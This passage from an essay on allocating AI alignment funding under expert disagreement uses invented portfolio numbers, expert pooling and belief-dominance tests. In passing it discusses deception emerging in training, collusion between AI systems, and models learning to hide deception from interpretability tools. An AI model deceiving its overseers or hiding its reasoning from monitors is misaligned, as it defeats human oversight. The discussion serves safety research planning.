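| Multi-agent security | 4.57 | 4.00 | 0.34 |
| Detecting unmeasured or latent capabilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 0.29 |

Answers spread evenly over the five-point scale would have a variance of about 2. The variance for verifiable architectures, the most theoretical of the six areas, is well above that, so the 12 raters tended towards opposite ends of the scale. Probably few of them saw it as the moderately good bet that its average importance of 3.92 suggests. They had all chosen to rate this category as a match for their own expertise. With so few raters, one or two unusual answers can change the variance a lot, but the pattern is what one would expect if the value of theory depends on a person's worldview much more than the value of good tests does.

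The promise scores cannot be converted directly into percentage points of risk removed, and a score of 20 does not mean twice the reduction of a score of 10. The harm threshold is far below the catastrophes on which the worldviews differ, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a two-year horizon counts against slow research. The field has also changed since early 2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international statement from July 2026, has a separate heading for assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

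A bigger problem is that the averages combine worldviews a funder needs to keep apart. The survey had no question about how hard respondents thought alignment was, so nobody can calculate separate scores for optimists and pessimists. A more useful survey would describe a worldview, then ask experts to assume it is correct and estimate how much risk each of several whole portfolios would remove.

### An invented example

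This small example uses invented numbers in place of results from such a survey. The numbers are not estimates of what real research would achieve.

A funder splits a budget into four equal units and gives each unit to one of three agendas. Agenda A is training and testing, B is scalable oversight together with interpretability, and C is theory. There are 15 possible portfolios. The portfolio (1, 2, 1), for example, gives one unit to A, two to B and one to C.

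The three worldviews correspond roughly to levels 1–3, 4–7 and 8–9 of Martin's scale. (At level 10 no alignment research helps.) The first unit given to each agenda removes the following number of percentage points of risk:

| Agenda | Easy | Middle | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: training and testing | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B: oversight and interpretability | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| C: theory | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Under Easy, better training prevents most failures, oversight catches a few remaining errors, and theory is unnecessary. Under Middle, training still helps, but oversight prevents most catastrophes. Under Hard, training achieves nothing, and theory offers the best chance, though not a very good one. The example leaves out Narayanan and Kapoor's normal-technology view, which holds that institutions outside alignment research would provide most of the protection.

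Square roots represent diminishing returns. Two units remove about 1.41 times as much risk as one unit, three remove 1.73 times as much and four remove twice as much. The total risk removed, in percentage points, is:

- Easy: 2√a + √b
- Middle: 2√a + 6√b + 2√c
- Hard: √b + 3√c

For example, (1, 2, 1) removes 2 + 6 × 1.414 + 2 = 12.49 points under Middle. The full table follows, with the best result under each worldview in bold.

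| Portfolio (a, b, c) | Easy | Middle | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0) | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| (3, 1, 0) | **4.46** | 9.46 | 1.00 |
| (3, 0, 1) | 3.46 | 5.46 | 3.00 |
| (2, 2, 0) | 4.24 | 11.31 | 1.41 |
| (2, 1, 1) | 3.83 | 10.83 | 4.00 |
| (2, 0, 2) | 2.83 | 5.66 | 4.24 |
| (1, 3, 0) | 3.73 | 12.39 | 1.73 |
| (1, 2, 1) | 3.41 | **12.49** | 4.41 |
| (1, 1, 2) | 3.00 | 10.83 | 5.24 |
| (1, 0, 3) | 2.00 | 5.46 | 5.20 |
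| (0, 4, 0) | 2.00 | 12.00 | 2.00 |
| (0, 3, 1) | 1.73 | 12.39 | 4.73 |
| (0, 2, 2) | 1.41 | 11.31 | 5.66 |
| (0, 1, 3) | 1.00 | 9.46 | **6.20** |
| (0, 0, 4) | 0.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 |

Each of the three worldviews has a different best portfolio, and each of these portfolios includes more than one agenda. The loss from planning for the wrong worldview depends on which one was assumed and which is right. The best portfolio for Easy removes only 1 point if Hard is right, while the best portfolio for Middle removes at least 3.41 points under every worldview.

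The formulas assume that each extra unit helps less than the one before, that the agendas' benefits simply add up, and that no agenda makes things worse. Real research can violate all three assumptions.

### Research that helps only when finished

Some projects achieve little until they are complete. A proof with a gap may guarantee nothing, and a single vulnerability can let an attacker into an otherwise secure computer system. O'Brien and colleagues found several areas that looked important but hard to advance with $10 million. Access control, for instance, scored 4.75 for importance and only 2.75 for tractability. They suggest that such areas need larger programmes lasting several years.

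Suppose theory removes no risk under Hard until it has three units, and then works as before. Portfolio (1, 1, 2) would remove 1.00 points of risk instead of 5.24, and (1, 2, 1) would remove 1.41 instead of 4.41, while (0, 1, 3) would still remove 6.20. Diminishing returns usually favour spreading money widely, but in this case doing so would waste whatever went to theory. A threshold normally applies to the whole field's spending, though, so a small grant can be worthwhile if other funders have already brought the agenda close to it.

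Uncertainty about the threshold also removes the sudden jump in expected benefit. If theory will remove 6 points once it is finished, and finishing is equally likely to take one, two, three or four units, then each unit adds a 25% chance of success, worth 1.5 points, and the expected benefit rises in a straight line. The first unit is worth funding again, but returns no longer diminish with later units.

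Some research is useful only after it passes a threshold of progress, but researchers can sometimes avoid this by choosing a less ambitious goal. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes work that uses simple tools to detect particular problems, such as hidden goals, without first reverse-engineering the whole model. Partial progress on these tools is useful immediately. A complete account of how a model works might provide stronger assurance, but a funder could pay for most of the work without ever getting that account.

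### Agendas that need each other

Hubinger's research plan depends heavily on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them. One use is to train a model with a fault that only interpretability tools can detect, then practise removing it. Knowing the fault in advance makes it easier to tell whether the tools work, and the tools may be the only way to tell whether a repair succeeded.

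In the example, (1, 3, 0) and (0, 3, 1) both remove 12.39 points under Middle. If A and B together remove one extra point whenever both have funding, (1, 3, 0) removes 13.39 and the two no longer tie. A list of scores for separate agendas cannot represent that extra point. The O'Brien survey has the same limitation because its respondents rated one area at a time.

The example combines oversight and interpretability in B, which hides one such connection. At level 6 of Martin's scale, neither is sufficient alone, because overseers need interpretability tools to know what to penalise. A funder who scored the two as separate agendas could easily undervalue both.

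### Methods that fail together

Developers often justify combining several imperfect safety methods as defence in depth, the engineering practice of layering protections so that one can fail safely. Dung and Mai show how much this depends on the layers failing for different reasons. If ten methods each fail 10% of the time, independently, they will all fail in only one in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, the chance of total failure is still 10%, the same as with one method.

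Even a small chance of a shared weakness removes most of the benefit of funding many methods. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI systems have a property that defeats all ten methods. The chance of total failure is then at least 5%, no matter how many more methods with the same weakness the funder adds.

Dung and Mai assessed seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might make them fail, including a sudden jump in capability, deception that emerges early in training, and collusion between AI systems. Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are vulnerable to the same five conditions, largely because all three add alignment to a model after conventional training. Six of the seven methods could fail if a system behaves well in training but generalises badly to new situations.

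Debate did better when combined with representation engineering, a form of interpretability in which researchers find and alter the internal signals linked to concepts such as honesty. Debate might expose early deception that representation engineering might miss. Unlike debate, representation engineering does not depend on people being able to judge an argument. The only weakness they clearly share is bad generalisation. Dung and Mai therefore recommend much more research on how to build debate into conventional training. If that works, and the two methods prove compatible, developers could add representation engineering as a further layer.

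They also argue that funders should often prefer a less reliable method whose weaknesses differ from those of existing methods to a more reliable one that shares them. A calculation supports this. If a developer already has a method that fails 10% of the time, adding a second that fails in the same cases leaves the chance of both failing at 10%, while adding an independent method that fails 40% of the time reduces it to 4%.

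Their comparison is a starting point, as they stress. It relies on theoretical judgement and mostly gives yes-or-no answers where a funder would want probabilities. In the table, they mark iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. The general argument about correlation is much stronger than any single entry in the table.

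Worldviews already account for part of this correlation. In the example, A removes nothing under Hard, even with all four units, because we assume that all training methods fail together there. But methods can also overlap within a worldview. If B prevents only failures that A already prevents under Easy, the portfolio (2, 1, 1) removes 2.83 points under that worldview instead of 3.83.

Automating research could also make separate agendas fail together. A reader commenting on *Alignment is not solved* points out that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes. If one AI model, or several closely related ones, did most of the research, the same subtle errors of judgement could affect every agenda. A funder supporting ten lines of work could then have much less diversity than they would expect from the list of grants.

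### Agendas that might do harm

Some pessimists think that certain alignment research has negative value because it increases the risk. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* gives two reasons. Better human feedback makes models more useful, which speeds up AI development. It can also remove the visible signs of misalignment without removing the cause, so that developers trust a misaligned system.

The second reason applies even if companies would have done the work anyway, because doing more of it could hide the problem more thoroughly. According to the article, though, a method that cannot align powerful systems may still be worth developing if researchers need it to reach a better one, or if nobody else would develop it.

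Interpretability attracts a milder version of the complaint. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* concedes that it could help with weakly superintelligent systems, but argues that it gets more effort than its promise justifies, because current techniques would fail after a sharp left turn. One reply to the post agrees that the field neglects harder problems, but says nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major advance in capabilities that would not have happened otherwise. Dung and Mai warn that if developers train a model against what their interpretability tools detect, the model may learn to hide deception from those tools.

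Respondents to the 2025 survey could not use its scores to say that research would increase risk. The lowest importance rating meant only that they strongly disagreed that the research would reduce risk. In a written comment on forecasting new capabilities, the top-ranked area, one respondent worried that the research could speed up those capabilities and cancel out the benefit.

If each unit given to A added half a point of risk under Hard, portfolio (3, 1, 0) would go from removing 1 point to adding half a point, and (2, 1, 1) would fall from 4.00 to 3.00. The optimist and the pessimist would disagree about whether some grants should be made at all, and a pessimist might pay to prevent one. The list of 15 portfolios would also be incomplete, because every portfolio on it spends the whole budget, and a funder has to consider leaving some money unspent when an agenda can do harm.

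## Averaging the experts and maximising expected value

The traditional way to handle disagreement among experts is to fund whichever portfolio has the highest expected value under a weighted average of their beliefs. Statisticians call this average a linear pool, and *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) describes it as the prevalent way to combine forecasts. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, trace it to a 1961 paper by Stone, or even to Laplace. In the notation used for beliefs earlier, it is:

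f_pool(z | x) = w₁ f₁(z | x) + w₂ f₂(z | x) + … + wₙ fₙ(z | x)

The weights w are fixed, none is negative, and they add up to 1. If two equally weighted experts give a portfolio a 30% and a 5% chance of producing a working method of oversight, the pooled chance is 17.5%. Expected value is also a weighted sum, so the funder can skip the distributions and average the expected values directly:

V(x, f_pool) = w₁ V(x, f₁) + w₂ V(x, f₂) + … + wₙ V(x, fₙ)

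In the worked example, with a weight of one third on each of Easy, Middle and Hard, portfolio (1, 2, 1) removes (3.41 + 12.49 + 4.41) / 3 = 6.77 points of risk on average. This is the highest average of any portfolio, followed by (1, 1, 2) with 6.36 and (0, 3, 1) with 6.29.

### The case for one set of weights

A funder who uses different weights for different decisions can end up worse off under every worldview. Suppose the only worldviews are Easy and Hard, and the funder is considering two changes to the portfolio. The first would remove 3 more points of risk under Hard and 1 fewer under Easy. The funder treats Hard as 20% likely and rejects the change, because 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2. The second would remove 2 more points under Hard and 2 fewer under Easy. This time the funder treats Hard as 60% likely and accepts the change, because 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4. Accepting only the first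 change would have removed one more point of risk under both worldviews.

Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem gives a more general argument. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision Theory* explains, Savage started from rules that a reasonable person's preferences should obey. One is that the person can rank any two options and that the rankings never run in a circle. Another, the "sure-thing principle", is that a person choosing between two options should ignore any circumstances in which both have the same result. Savage proved that anyone who obeys these rules and a few others chooses as if they had a single set of probabilities and were maximising expected utility. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* considers theorems of this kind the most compelling arguments for maximising expected utility.

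Not everyone accepts the rules. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, yet many of them also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Removing a 66% chance of $2,400 from both options in the first pair gives the second pair, so the sure-thing principle requires anyone who prefers the certain $2,400 to prefer the 34% chance of $2,400 as well. People who choose differently say that a small risk of getting nothing matters more when they could have had a certain gain. A funder could feel the same about giving up a dependable reduction in risk.

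Savage's theorem shows that a consistent funder acts on some set of probabilities, but not that those probabilities should be an average of the experts'. Dietrich and List discuss a separate theorem that comes closer to justifying an average. Its conditions are that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities the experts give to that event, and that when all the experts agree completely, the pool agrees with them. If there are more than two possible states of the world, weighted averaging is the only method that meets both conditions.

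Dietrich and List nevertheless think that linear pooling is justified only as a fair way to represent the experts, and that it can make poor use of their evidence. For example, the pooled probability can depend on whether new evidence arrives before or after the pooling. Suppose one expert thinks there is an 80% chance that alignment is hard and another thinks 20%, and a test then gives a result that is four times more likely if alignment is hard than if it isn't. If each expert updates first, their probabilities rise to 94% and 50%, which average 72%. If the funder pools first, the same result raises the average from 50% to 80%.

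The discrepancy disappears if the funder treats the weights as probabilities that each expert's belief is right, and updates them along with the beliefs as evidence comes in. The first expert gave the observed result a higher probability than the second did, so the first expert's weight should rise. If the result had an 80% chance when alignment is hard and a 20% chance otherwise, the weights move from 50–50 to 68–32, and the average of the updated beliefs is again 80%. This interpretation of the weights is the best one for alignment funding, because each worldview is a rival account of how AI works.

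Geometric (or logarithmic) pooling avoids the discrepancy even with fixed weights. For each outcome, it multiplies the experts' probabilities together, each raised to the power of its expert's weight, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The choice of pooling method matters most when experts disagree widely. If one expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and another at 50%, the equal-weight linear pool gives 25.5% and the geometric pool about 9%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) reports that geometric pooling typically does better on real data, perhaps because it gives more influence to very low probabilities. But it notes that simple averaging frequently beats more sophisticated methods, which tend to overfit past data. Neither finding comes from questions like alignment, where nobody can yet check the answers.

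### Where the weights come from

With equal weights, the analyst doesn't have to judge which experts are more credible, but the result depends on how the analyst divides up the worldviews. If the analyst split Hard into two worldviews, one for level 8 of Martin's scale and one for level 9, its total weight would rise from one third to one half, even though no expert had changed their mind.

Experts' track records are a more principled basis for weighting them. The best-known method is Roger Cooke's Classical Model. Experts give ranges for "seed" questions to which the analyst knows, or will soon know, the answers. They earn more weight if the true answers fall within their ranges about as often as they should, and if the ranges are narrow enough to be informative. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) reports that equal weights often do about as well as performance-based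 weights for best estimates, but are worse at capturing uncertainty.

The method assumes that experts who did well on the seed questions will also do well on the real one. Hanea and Nane want seed questions with the same subject and format as the real question, and treat questions about past events in a neighbouring subject as a last resort. For alignment, the real question concerns systems that nobody has built. An analyst could use seed questions about next year's models, but experts who disagree about superhuman systems may make the same predictions about those models.

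Forecasting tournaments have not yet shown whose forecasts a funder should give more weight. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people forecast long-term threats to humanity, including AI. Some were subject experts and others were "superforecasters", people with proven forecasting records. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had performed about equally well overall, so these results give a funder no reason to prefer either group as a whole.

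A funder, or an adviser the funder trusts, therefore has to judge how plausible each worldview is after hearing the arguments. There is some evidence to guide this judgement, since some worldviews have predicted recent results better than others, but two careful people can still arrive at very different weights.

### When pooling spreads the money

Maximising expected value puts the whole budget into one research area when returns stay constant. If every unit in the example removed as much risk as the first, a unit would remove 1.33 points on average in training and testing (A), 2.67 in oversight and interpretability (B) and 1.67 in theory (C), so the funder would give all four units to B.

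With diminishing returns, the funder gives each unit of money to whichever area would remove the most risk with it, averaged over the worldviews. The first unit still goes to B, but a second unit there would remove only 1.10 points, so the next goes to C for 1.67 and the one after to A for 1.33. The fourth goes to B, which gives a final portfolio of (1, 2, 1).

Thresholds can have the opposite effect. If theory removes no risk under Hard until it has three units, as in the variation described earlier, the best choice under equal weights becomes (1, 3, 0). Theory gets nothing because one unit would no longer help under Hard and three would take too much from oversight.

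The argument for diversification in finance adds little here. Investors diversify partly because they dislike large swings in their wealth and will accept a lower average return to avoid them. But a funder who only wants to make catastrophe less likely should be indifferent between cutting its probability by 6 percentage points for certain and a one-in-three chance of cutting it by 18, because the overall probability of catastrophe is the same either way. Such a funder spreads money because returns diminish, and has no reason to accept a smaller expected reduction in risk for the sake of variety.

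### Probability alone is the wrong weight

Some alignment researchers suggest a simpler rule of dividing people among difficulty levels in proportion to how likely each level is. This avoids the mistake of working only on the most likely level and leaving the others uncovered, but it doesn't account for how much the work at each level would achieve.

Suppose the funder puts 50% on Easy and 25% each on Middle and Hard. Funding each agenda in proportion to the probability of the worldview that favours it gives (2, 1, 1), which removes 5.62 points on average. Portfolio (1, 2, 1) removes 5.93, although Easy is twice as likely as Middle. Moving a unit from training to oversight reduces the points removed by only 0.41 if Easy is right and increases them by 1.66 if Middle is right.

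The proportional rule is exactly right only if each agenda helps at one level of difficulty, all are equally effective at their own level, and every doubling of an agenda's funding removes the same amount of risk. If the reduction in risk instead grows with the square root of funding, as in the example, the best shares are proportional to the squares of the probabilities. For probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, those shares would be about 78%, 20% and 2% of the budget.

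A rival rule is to concentrate on the worlds where extra work changes the outcome, which *Different senses of alignment by default* calls "affectable worlds". It sets out five positions, ranging from the view that advanced AI is bound to be aligned to the view that only radical limits on AI development can prevent disaster. One position between these is "tractable alignment", which holds that the problem needs a special effort and that the effort is likely to succeed. The author gives this position a probability a little below 50% but still focuses on it because, as noted earlier, extra work can reduce risk the most when alignment is moderately hard.

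Simple arithmetic supports the idea. Suppose a research programme halves the odds of catastrophe, whatever they were initially. A risk of 5% falls to 2.6%, a risk of 50% falls to 33%, and a risk of 99% falls to 98%. The reduction is about 17 percentage points in the middle case and at most 2.4 in the others. In the worked example, Middle has a third of the weight but accounts for 61% of the expected value of (1, 2, 1).

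A funder who planned for Middle alone would also choose (1, 2, 1), but only because of the particular numbers. If theory did nothing under Middle, planning for Middle alone would lead to (1, 3, 0), while equal weights on all three worldviews would still lead to (1, 2, 1), because the first unit of theory adds enough under Hard to outweigh what is lost under Middle. The expected-value formula already includes the sound part of the argument, since it multiplies probability by effect for every world and adds up the results. Dropping all but the largest term is a shortcut that tempts people to plan for whichever world makes their own work matter most.

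The effect of extra work also depends on who does it. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) applies the same reasoning to when AI will automate its own research. It multiplies the probability of each date by "leverage", the expected impact if that date is right. People who can start useful work immediately may have the most leverage if automation comes by 2027, but funders probably have more leverage if it comes around 2035, because large sums take time to spend well.

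Forethought also estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30–50% more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one, partly because a slower transition carries less risk of extreme concentration of power. The worked example assumes that avoiding catastrophe is worth the same under every worldview. If it isn't, the funder has to multiply each worldview's points by the value of a future without catastrophe under that worldview.

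### The value of knowing which worldview is right

A funder who learned which worldview was correct before spending anything could pick the best portfolio for it. The value of information is the expected benefit of learning something before making a choice. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* traces the idea to work by Robert Schlaifer and Howard Raiffa around 1960.

In the example, the best portfolio for each view removes 4.46 points under Easy, 12.49 under Middle and 6.20 under Hard. With equal weights, a funder who expects to learn which view is right can expect to remove 7.72 points. Without that knowledge, the best average is 6.77, so the knowledge is worth about 0.94 points (calculated before rounding). Learning that Easy is right adds 1.05 points, and learning that Hard is right adds 1.78. Learning that Middle is right adds nothing, because the funder would have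 chosen (1, 2, 1) anyway.

This is a sizeable benefit, about 14% more risk removed for the same money. But it would not justify giving up one of the four units to get it, because the best portfolios of three units remove only 6.52 points on average. If the funder could divide units into fractions, the trade would be slightly better than keeping all four units, so certainty is worth at most about a quarter of the budget in this example.

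Real studies would not provide certainty. Suppose a study reports either "hard" or "not hard" and is right 80% of the time, whichever worldview is true. A report of "hard" raises the probability of Hard from a third to two thirds and moves the best choice to (0, 2, 2). A report of "not hard" leaves the best choice unchanged. The study is worth only 0.12 points. Information has value to a funder only if it could change what they fund, so a study that is right 70% of the time is worth nothing, because (1, 2, 1) remains the best choice whatever it reports.

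Some researchers argue that measuring the difficulty of alignment could nonetheless be one of the best uses of money, because it may be much easier than solving the problem. Researchers can show that deception arises in small AI systems under particular conditions without knowing how to cure it. They could also test each worldview's predictions about present models. The calculation above leaves out the further benefits of informing governments and other funders. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 essay, argues that clear evidence that alignment is about as hard as the Apollo programme would justify a dramatic increase in funding, while evidence that it is closer to P versus NP would make a pause in AI development the only rational course.

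The essay's own attempt shows that the measurement still needs a lot of work. It estimates that making steam engines safe took 15,000–30,000 person-years and that Apollo, including the rocketry before it, took 3.3–3.7 million. It estimates that alignment has received between 3,600 and 27,000 so far, and guesses that 10–20% of the work is done. It concludes that alignment is harder than making steam engines safe but probably easier than Apollo. Most of the figures are rough estimates by AI models, which disagreed considerably about alignment. More importantly, the conclusion depends on the guess about how much of the work is done, and someone who expects current methods to fail on superhuman systems would reject that guess.

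Any study of today's models has a similar limit, since a world at level 8 of Martin's scale can look like one at level 3 until capabilities jump. Measurement is a good investment where the worldviews predict different results for systems that researchers can build now, but they often predict the same results on the disputes that matter most to pessimists.

### Objections to pooling

Critics of pooling say nobody can defend the weights. If there were an agreed way to set them, the funder would not face deep uncertainty.

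Defenders reply that a funder who refuses to state weights often acts on them anyway. If Easy and Middle have equal weight, someone who chooses (0, 1, 3) to maximise the risk removed acts as if Hard had more than about two thirds of the total. Stating that weight at least lets other people challenge it.

The weights may not need to be precise, either. If Easy and Middle share the remaining weight equally, (1, 2, 1) is the best choice for any weight on Hard from about 4% to 55%, so advisers who put Hard at 10% and 50% would recommend the same grants. A funder should always check whether the best portfolio stays the same across all reasonable weights, and sometimes this settles the choice. But if reasonable weights for Hard ran from 10% to 80%, at least (1, 2, 1), (0, 2, 2) and (0, 1, 3) would remain in contention, and a funder could not use pooling to choose among them.

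Averages can also hide the disagreement that made the decision difficult. Portfolios (2, 1, 1) and (0, 3, 1) have nearly equal averages of 6.22 and 6.29, but under Easy the first removes more than twice as much risk as the second. A board that saw only the averages would think there was little to discuss. Showing the result under each worldview beside the average gives the board this information, although the rule still ranks portfolios by the average alone.

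A more serious problem is that the worldview with the largest estimated effects has the most influence on the choice. If the experts behind Hard tripled all their estimates, the best choice under equal weights would move from (1, 2, 1) to (0, 2, 2), and training would lose its funding. Raising Hard's weight from a third to 60% would change the choice in the same way. An expert who knows how the funder will use the estimates therefore has a reason to exaggerate, and an honest but overconfident expert would distort the choice just as much.

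If the larger estimates are correct, however, the funder should want this change. One proposed safeguard is to rescale every worldview so that its best portfolio scores the same. That would remove the reward for exaggeration, but it would also treat the 4.46 points at stake under Easy as being as important as the 12.49 at stake under Middle. When the experts disagree about facts, the funder needs to know about those differences.

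It is better to examine how the experts arrived at their numbers. An expert's estimate of the risk a portfolio would remove cannot exceed their estimate of the total risk, and an expert who triples an estimate should be able to say which of the smaller judgements behind it has changed. These checks work because everyone is estimating the same quantity. Utilities are different because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, one person's cannot be compared with another's without further assumptions. If the worldviews also differ about what is valuable, a threefold difference may reflect only the choice of units.

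## Belief dominance

Pooling needs weights. Belief dominance does without them by applying the "never beaten everywhere" test, in which one portfolio dominates another if it is never worse under any belief and is better under at least one. Baker and colleagues write Φ for the set of plausible beliefs. Portfolio x then dominates portfolio x′ if

V(x, f) ≥ V(x′, f) for every f in Φ, and V(x, f) > V(x′, f) for at least one f in Φ

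V is expected value, as before, so the funder still must choose one way of valuing outcomes. A portfolio is non-dominated if no other available portfolio dominates it. Often neither of two portfolios dominates the other, so the test does not rank them.

### Where the idea comes from

Bewley, in *Knightian Decision Theory*, dropped completeness, Savage's rule that a person can rank any two options. Bewley's decision maker prefers one option to another only if it is better under every plausible belief. When neither option is, the person keeps the status quo, under a rule of "inertia". A funder's choice would then depend on its starting portfolio, so two foundations that consulted the same experts could keep opposite portfolios forever.

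Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, treat the incomplete ranking as half of a larger theory. They call a choice objectively rational if the decision maker can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince the decision maker that it is wrong. Belief dominance meets the objective standard because it requires agreement across all plausible beliefs, but it leaves gaps in the ranking where those beliefs conflict. People still have to decide in those cases, so they need a complete ranking that respects the objective one and fills its gaps. If they fill the gaps by choosing a certain result whenever there is no compelling case for an uncertain one, the result is maximin, which judges each option by its worst expected result. Gilboa and colleagues consider that extra requirement very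 demanding.

Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016) ask in *Robust Social Decisions* which beliefs a policy maker should use when the people affected disagree. In their example, the French government thinks a climate policy leaves a 10–50% chance of 4°C of warming, and the British government thinks the chance is 40–60%. If the two governments also have different interests, a European policy maker who wants to respect all their unanimous preferences can use only the probabilities that both find plausible, from 40% to 50%. If the policy maker has to respect unanimity only where their interests coincide, they can use any probability from 10% to 60%. The second case applies to alignment researchers who all want to avoid the same catastrophe, so a funder can put all their beliefs on the list.

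### Two similar tests

Economists use the word "dominance" for several tests that have the same form. Baker, Bosetti and Salo (2017), in *Finding Common Ground When Experts Disagree*, an earlier version of their study, set three of them side by side:

| Test | What stays fixed | What it ranks | What people disagree about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief dominance | How to value outcomes | Portfolios | How likely the outcomes are |
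| Pareto dominance | Beliefs | Portfolios | How much each criterion matters |
| Stochastic dominance | The portfolio | Probability distributions | How much risk to accept |

If one power station is both cheaper and safer than another, it Pareto-dominates the other, whatever weight a person puts on cost and safety. One probability distribution over income stochastically dominates another if everyone who prefers more money to less would choose it, however cautious they are. When the only outcomes are catastrophe and no catastrophe, attitudes to risk make no difference, because everyone who wants to avoid catastrophe prefers the option that makes it less likely.

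Belief dominance and Pareto dominance are mathematically equivalent, so the same software can find the non-dominated options for either, treating each worldview as a criterion. But a compromise between criteria differs from a compromise between worldviews. A power station that is fairly cheap and fairly safe provides some of both benefits, while a portfolio that does fairly well under Easy and under Hard can produce at most one of those results, because the two worldviews can't both be right.

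### From 15 portfolios to nine

The funder first calculates the expected value of every portfolio under every belief. The worked example has 15 portfolios and three worldviews, which gives 45 numbers. The funder then compares the portfolios in pairs and deletes any that another dominates, which removes six of the 15. Each cell below shows the percentage points of risk removed, first by the deleted portfolio and then by the one that dominates it.

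| Deleted | Rival | Easy | Middle | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0) | (3, 1, 0) | 4.00, 4.46 | 4.00, 9.46 | 0.00, 1.00 |
| (3, 0, 1) | (2, 1, 1) | 3.46, 3.83 | 5.46, 10.83 | 3.00, 4.00 |
| (2, 0, 2) | (1, 1, 2) | 2.83, 3.00 | 5.66, 10.83 | 4.24, 5.24 |
| (1, 0, 3) | (1, 1, 2) | 2.00, 3.00 | 5.46, 10.83 | 5.20, 5.24 |
| (0, 0, 4) | (0, 1, 3) | 0.00, 1.00 | 4.00, 9.46 | 6.00, 6.20 |
| (0, 4, 0) | (1, 2, 1) | 2.00, 3.41 | 12.00, 12.49 | 2.00, 4.41 |

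Five of the six portfolios include no spending on oversight and interpretability (B). The first unit of B would remove at least 1 point under every worldview, and each of these five portfolios includes some other unit that removes less than that.

The last step is to find which investments the nine non-dominated portfolios have in common. Baker and colleagues adapted their method for this from *Preference Programming for Robust Portfolio Modeling and Project Selection* (Liesiö, Mild and Salo, 2007). An investment is core if every non-dominated portfolio includes it, exterior if none does, and borderline if only some do. The next table shows how many of the nine portfolios include each unit.

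| Unit | A: training and testing | B: oversight and interpretability | C: theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Second | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Third | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first unit of B is core because any portfolio without it is worse than some other portfolio under at least one worldview and no better under the rest. The funder can therefore make that grant while the experts still disagree. The fourth unit of every agenda is exterior, so the funder should not put the whole budget into one agenda. Everything else is borderline, so the test settles how to spend only one of the four units.

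### What the test guarantees

If one portfolio dominates another under a list of beliefs, it also does at least as well under every weighted average of those beliefs. As in pooling, the expected values average along with the beliefs, and averaging cannot reverse an inequality that holds for every belief on the list. Exact ties aside, the best portfolio for any set of weights is therefore one that no other portfolio dominates, so a funder can remove the dominated portfolios before choosing weights without removing the best one.

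Simply asking each expert for the best portfolio would not give this assurance. The three worldviews have (3, 1, 0), (1, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 3) as their favourites. But with half the weight on Easy and half on Hard, the best choice is (1, 1, 2), which is nobody's favourite. (The guarantee also covers geometric pooling when there are only two outcomes, but it can fail when there are more.)

Baker and colleagues prove a similar result for cautious alternatives to pooling, including maximin and minimax regret. A portfolio that dominates another does at least as well under every belief, so it must rank at least as high under any of these rules. At least one of a rule's top choices is therefore always undominated. If two portfolios have the same worst result and one is better everywhere else, a rule based only on worst cases ranks them equally, so its top choices can include a dominated portfolio.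 The proof does not extend to dividing the budget among worldviews, which can produce a dominated portfolio, such as D in the four-portfolio table near the beginning.

Core and exterior investments also keep their status when the funder rules a belief out. This result comes from Liesiö and Salo (2012), *Scenario-based portfolio selection of investment projects with incomplete probability and utility information*. Fewer portfolios survive when there are fewer beliefs to satisfy (again apart from exact ties), and the remaining ones still share whatever all the earlier survivors had in common. If new evidence eliminated Easy, only (1, 2, 1), (0, 3, 1), (0, 2, 2) and (0, 1, 3) would remain. The first unit of B would still be core, and the first unit of theory would also become core. If the evidence eliminated Hard instead, the first unit of B would stay core and the first unit of training would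 also become core. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend spending research effort on the borderline investments, where the answers could change a decision.

Adding a belief works in the opposite direction. More portfolios can survive, and a core investment can become borderline.

Belief dominance also removes the incentive that pooling gives experts to exaggerate. If the experts behind Hard tripled all their estimates, the same nine portfolios would survive, because the test uses only each worldview's ranking of the portfolios and tripling doesn't change that ranking. An expert could still influence the result by misreporting the ranking.

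### Survivors that are never the best choice

In the worked example, each of the nine surviving portfolios is the best choice under some set of weights, but a portfolio can survive without being the best under any. This happens in the variation where theory removes no risk under Hard until it has three units. Seven portfolios then survive, including (0, 4, 0), which removes 2 points under Easy, 12 under Middle and 2 under Hard. No other portfolio matches it under all three worldviews, but no set of weights makes it the best.

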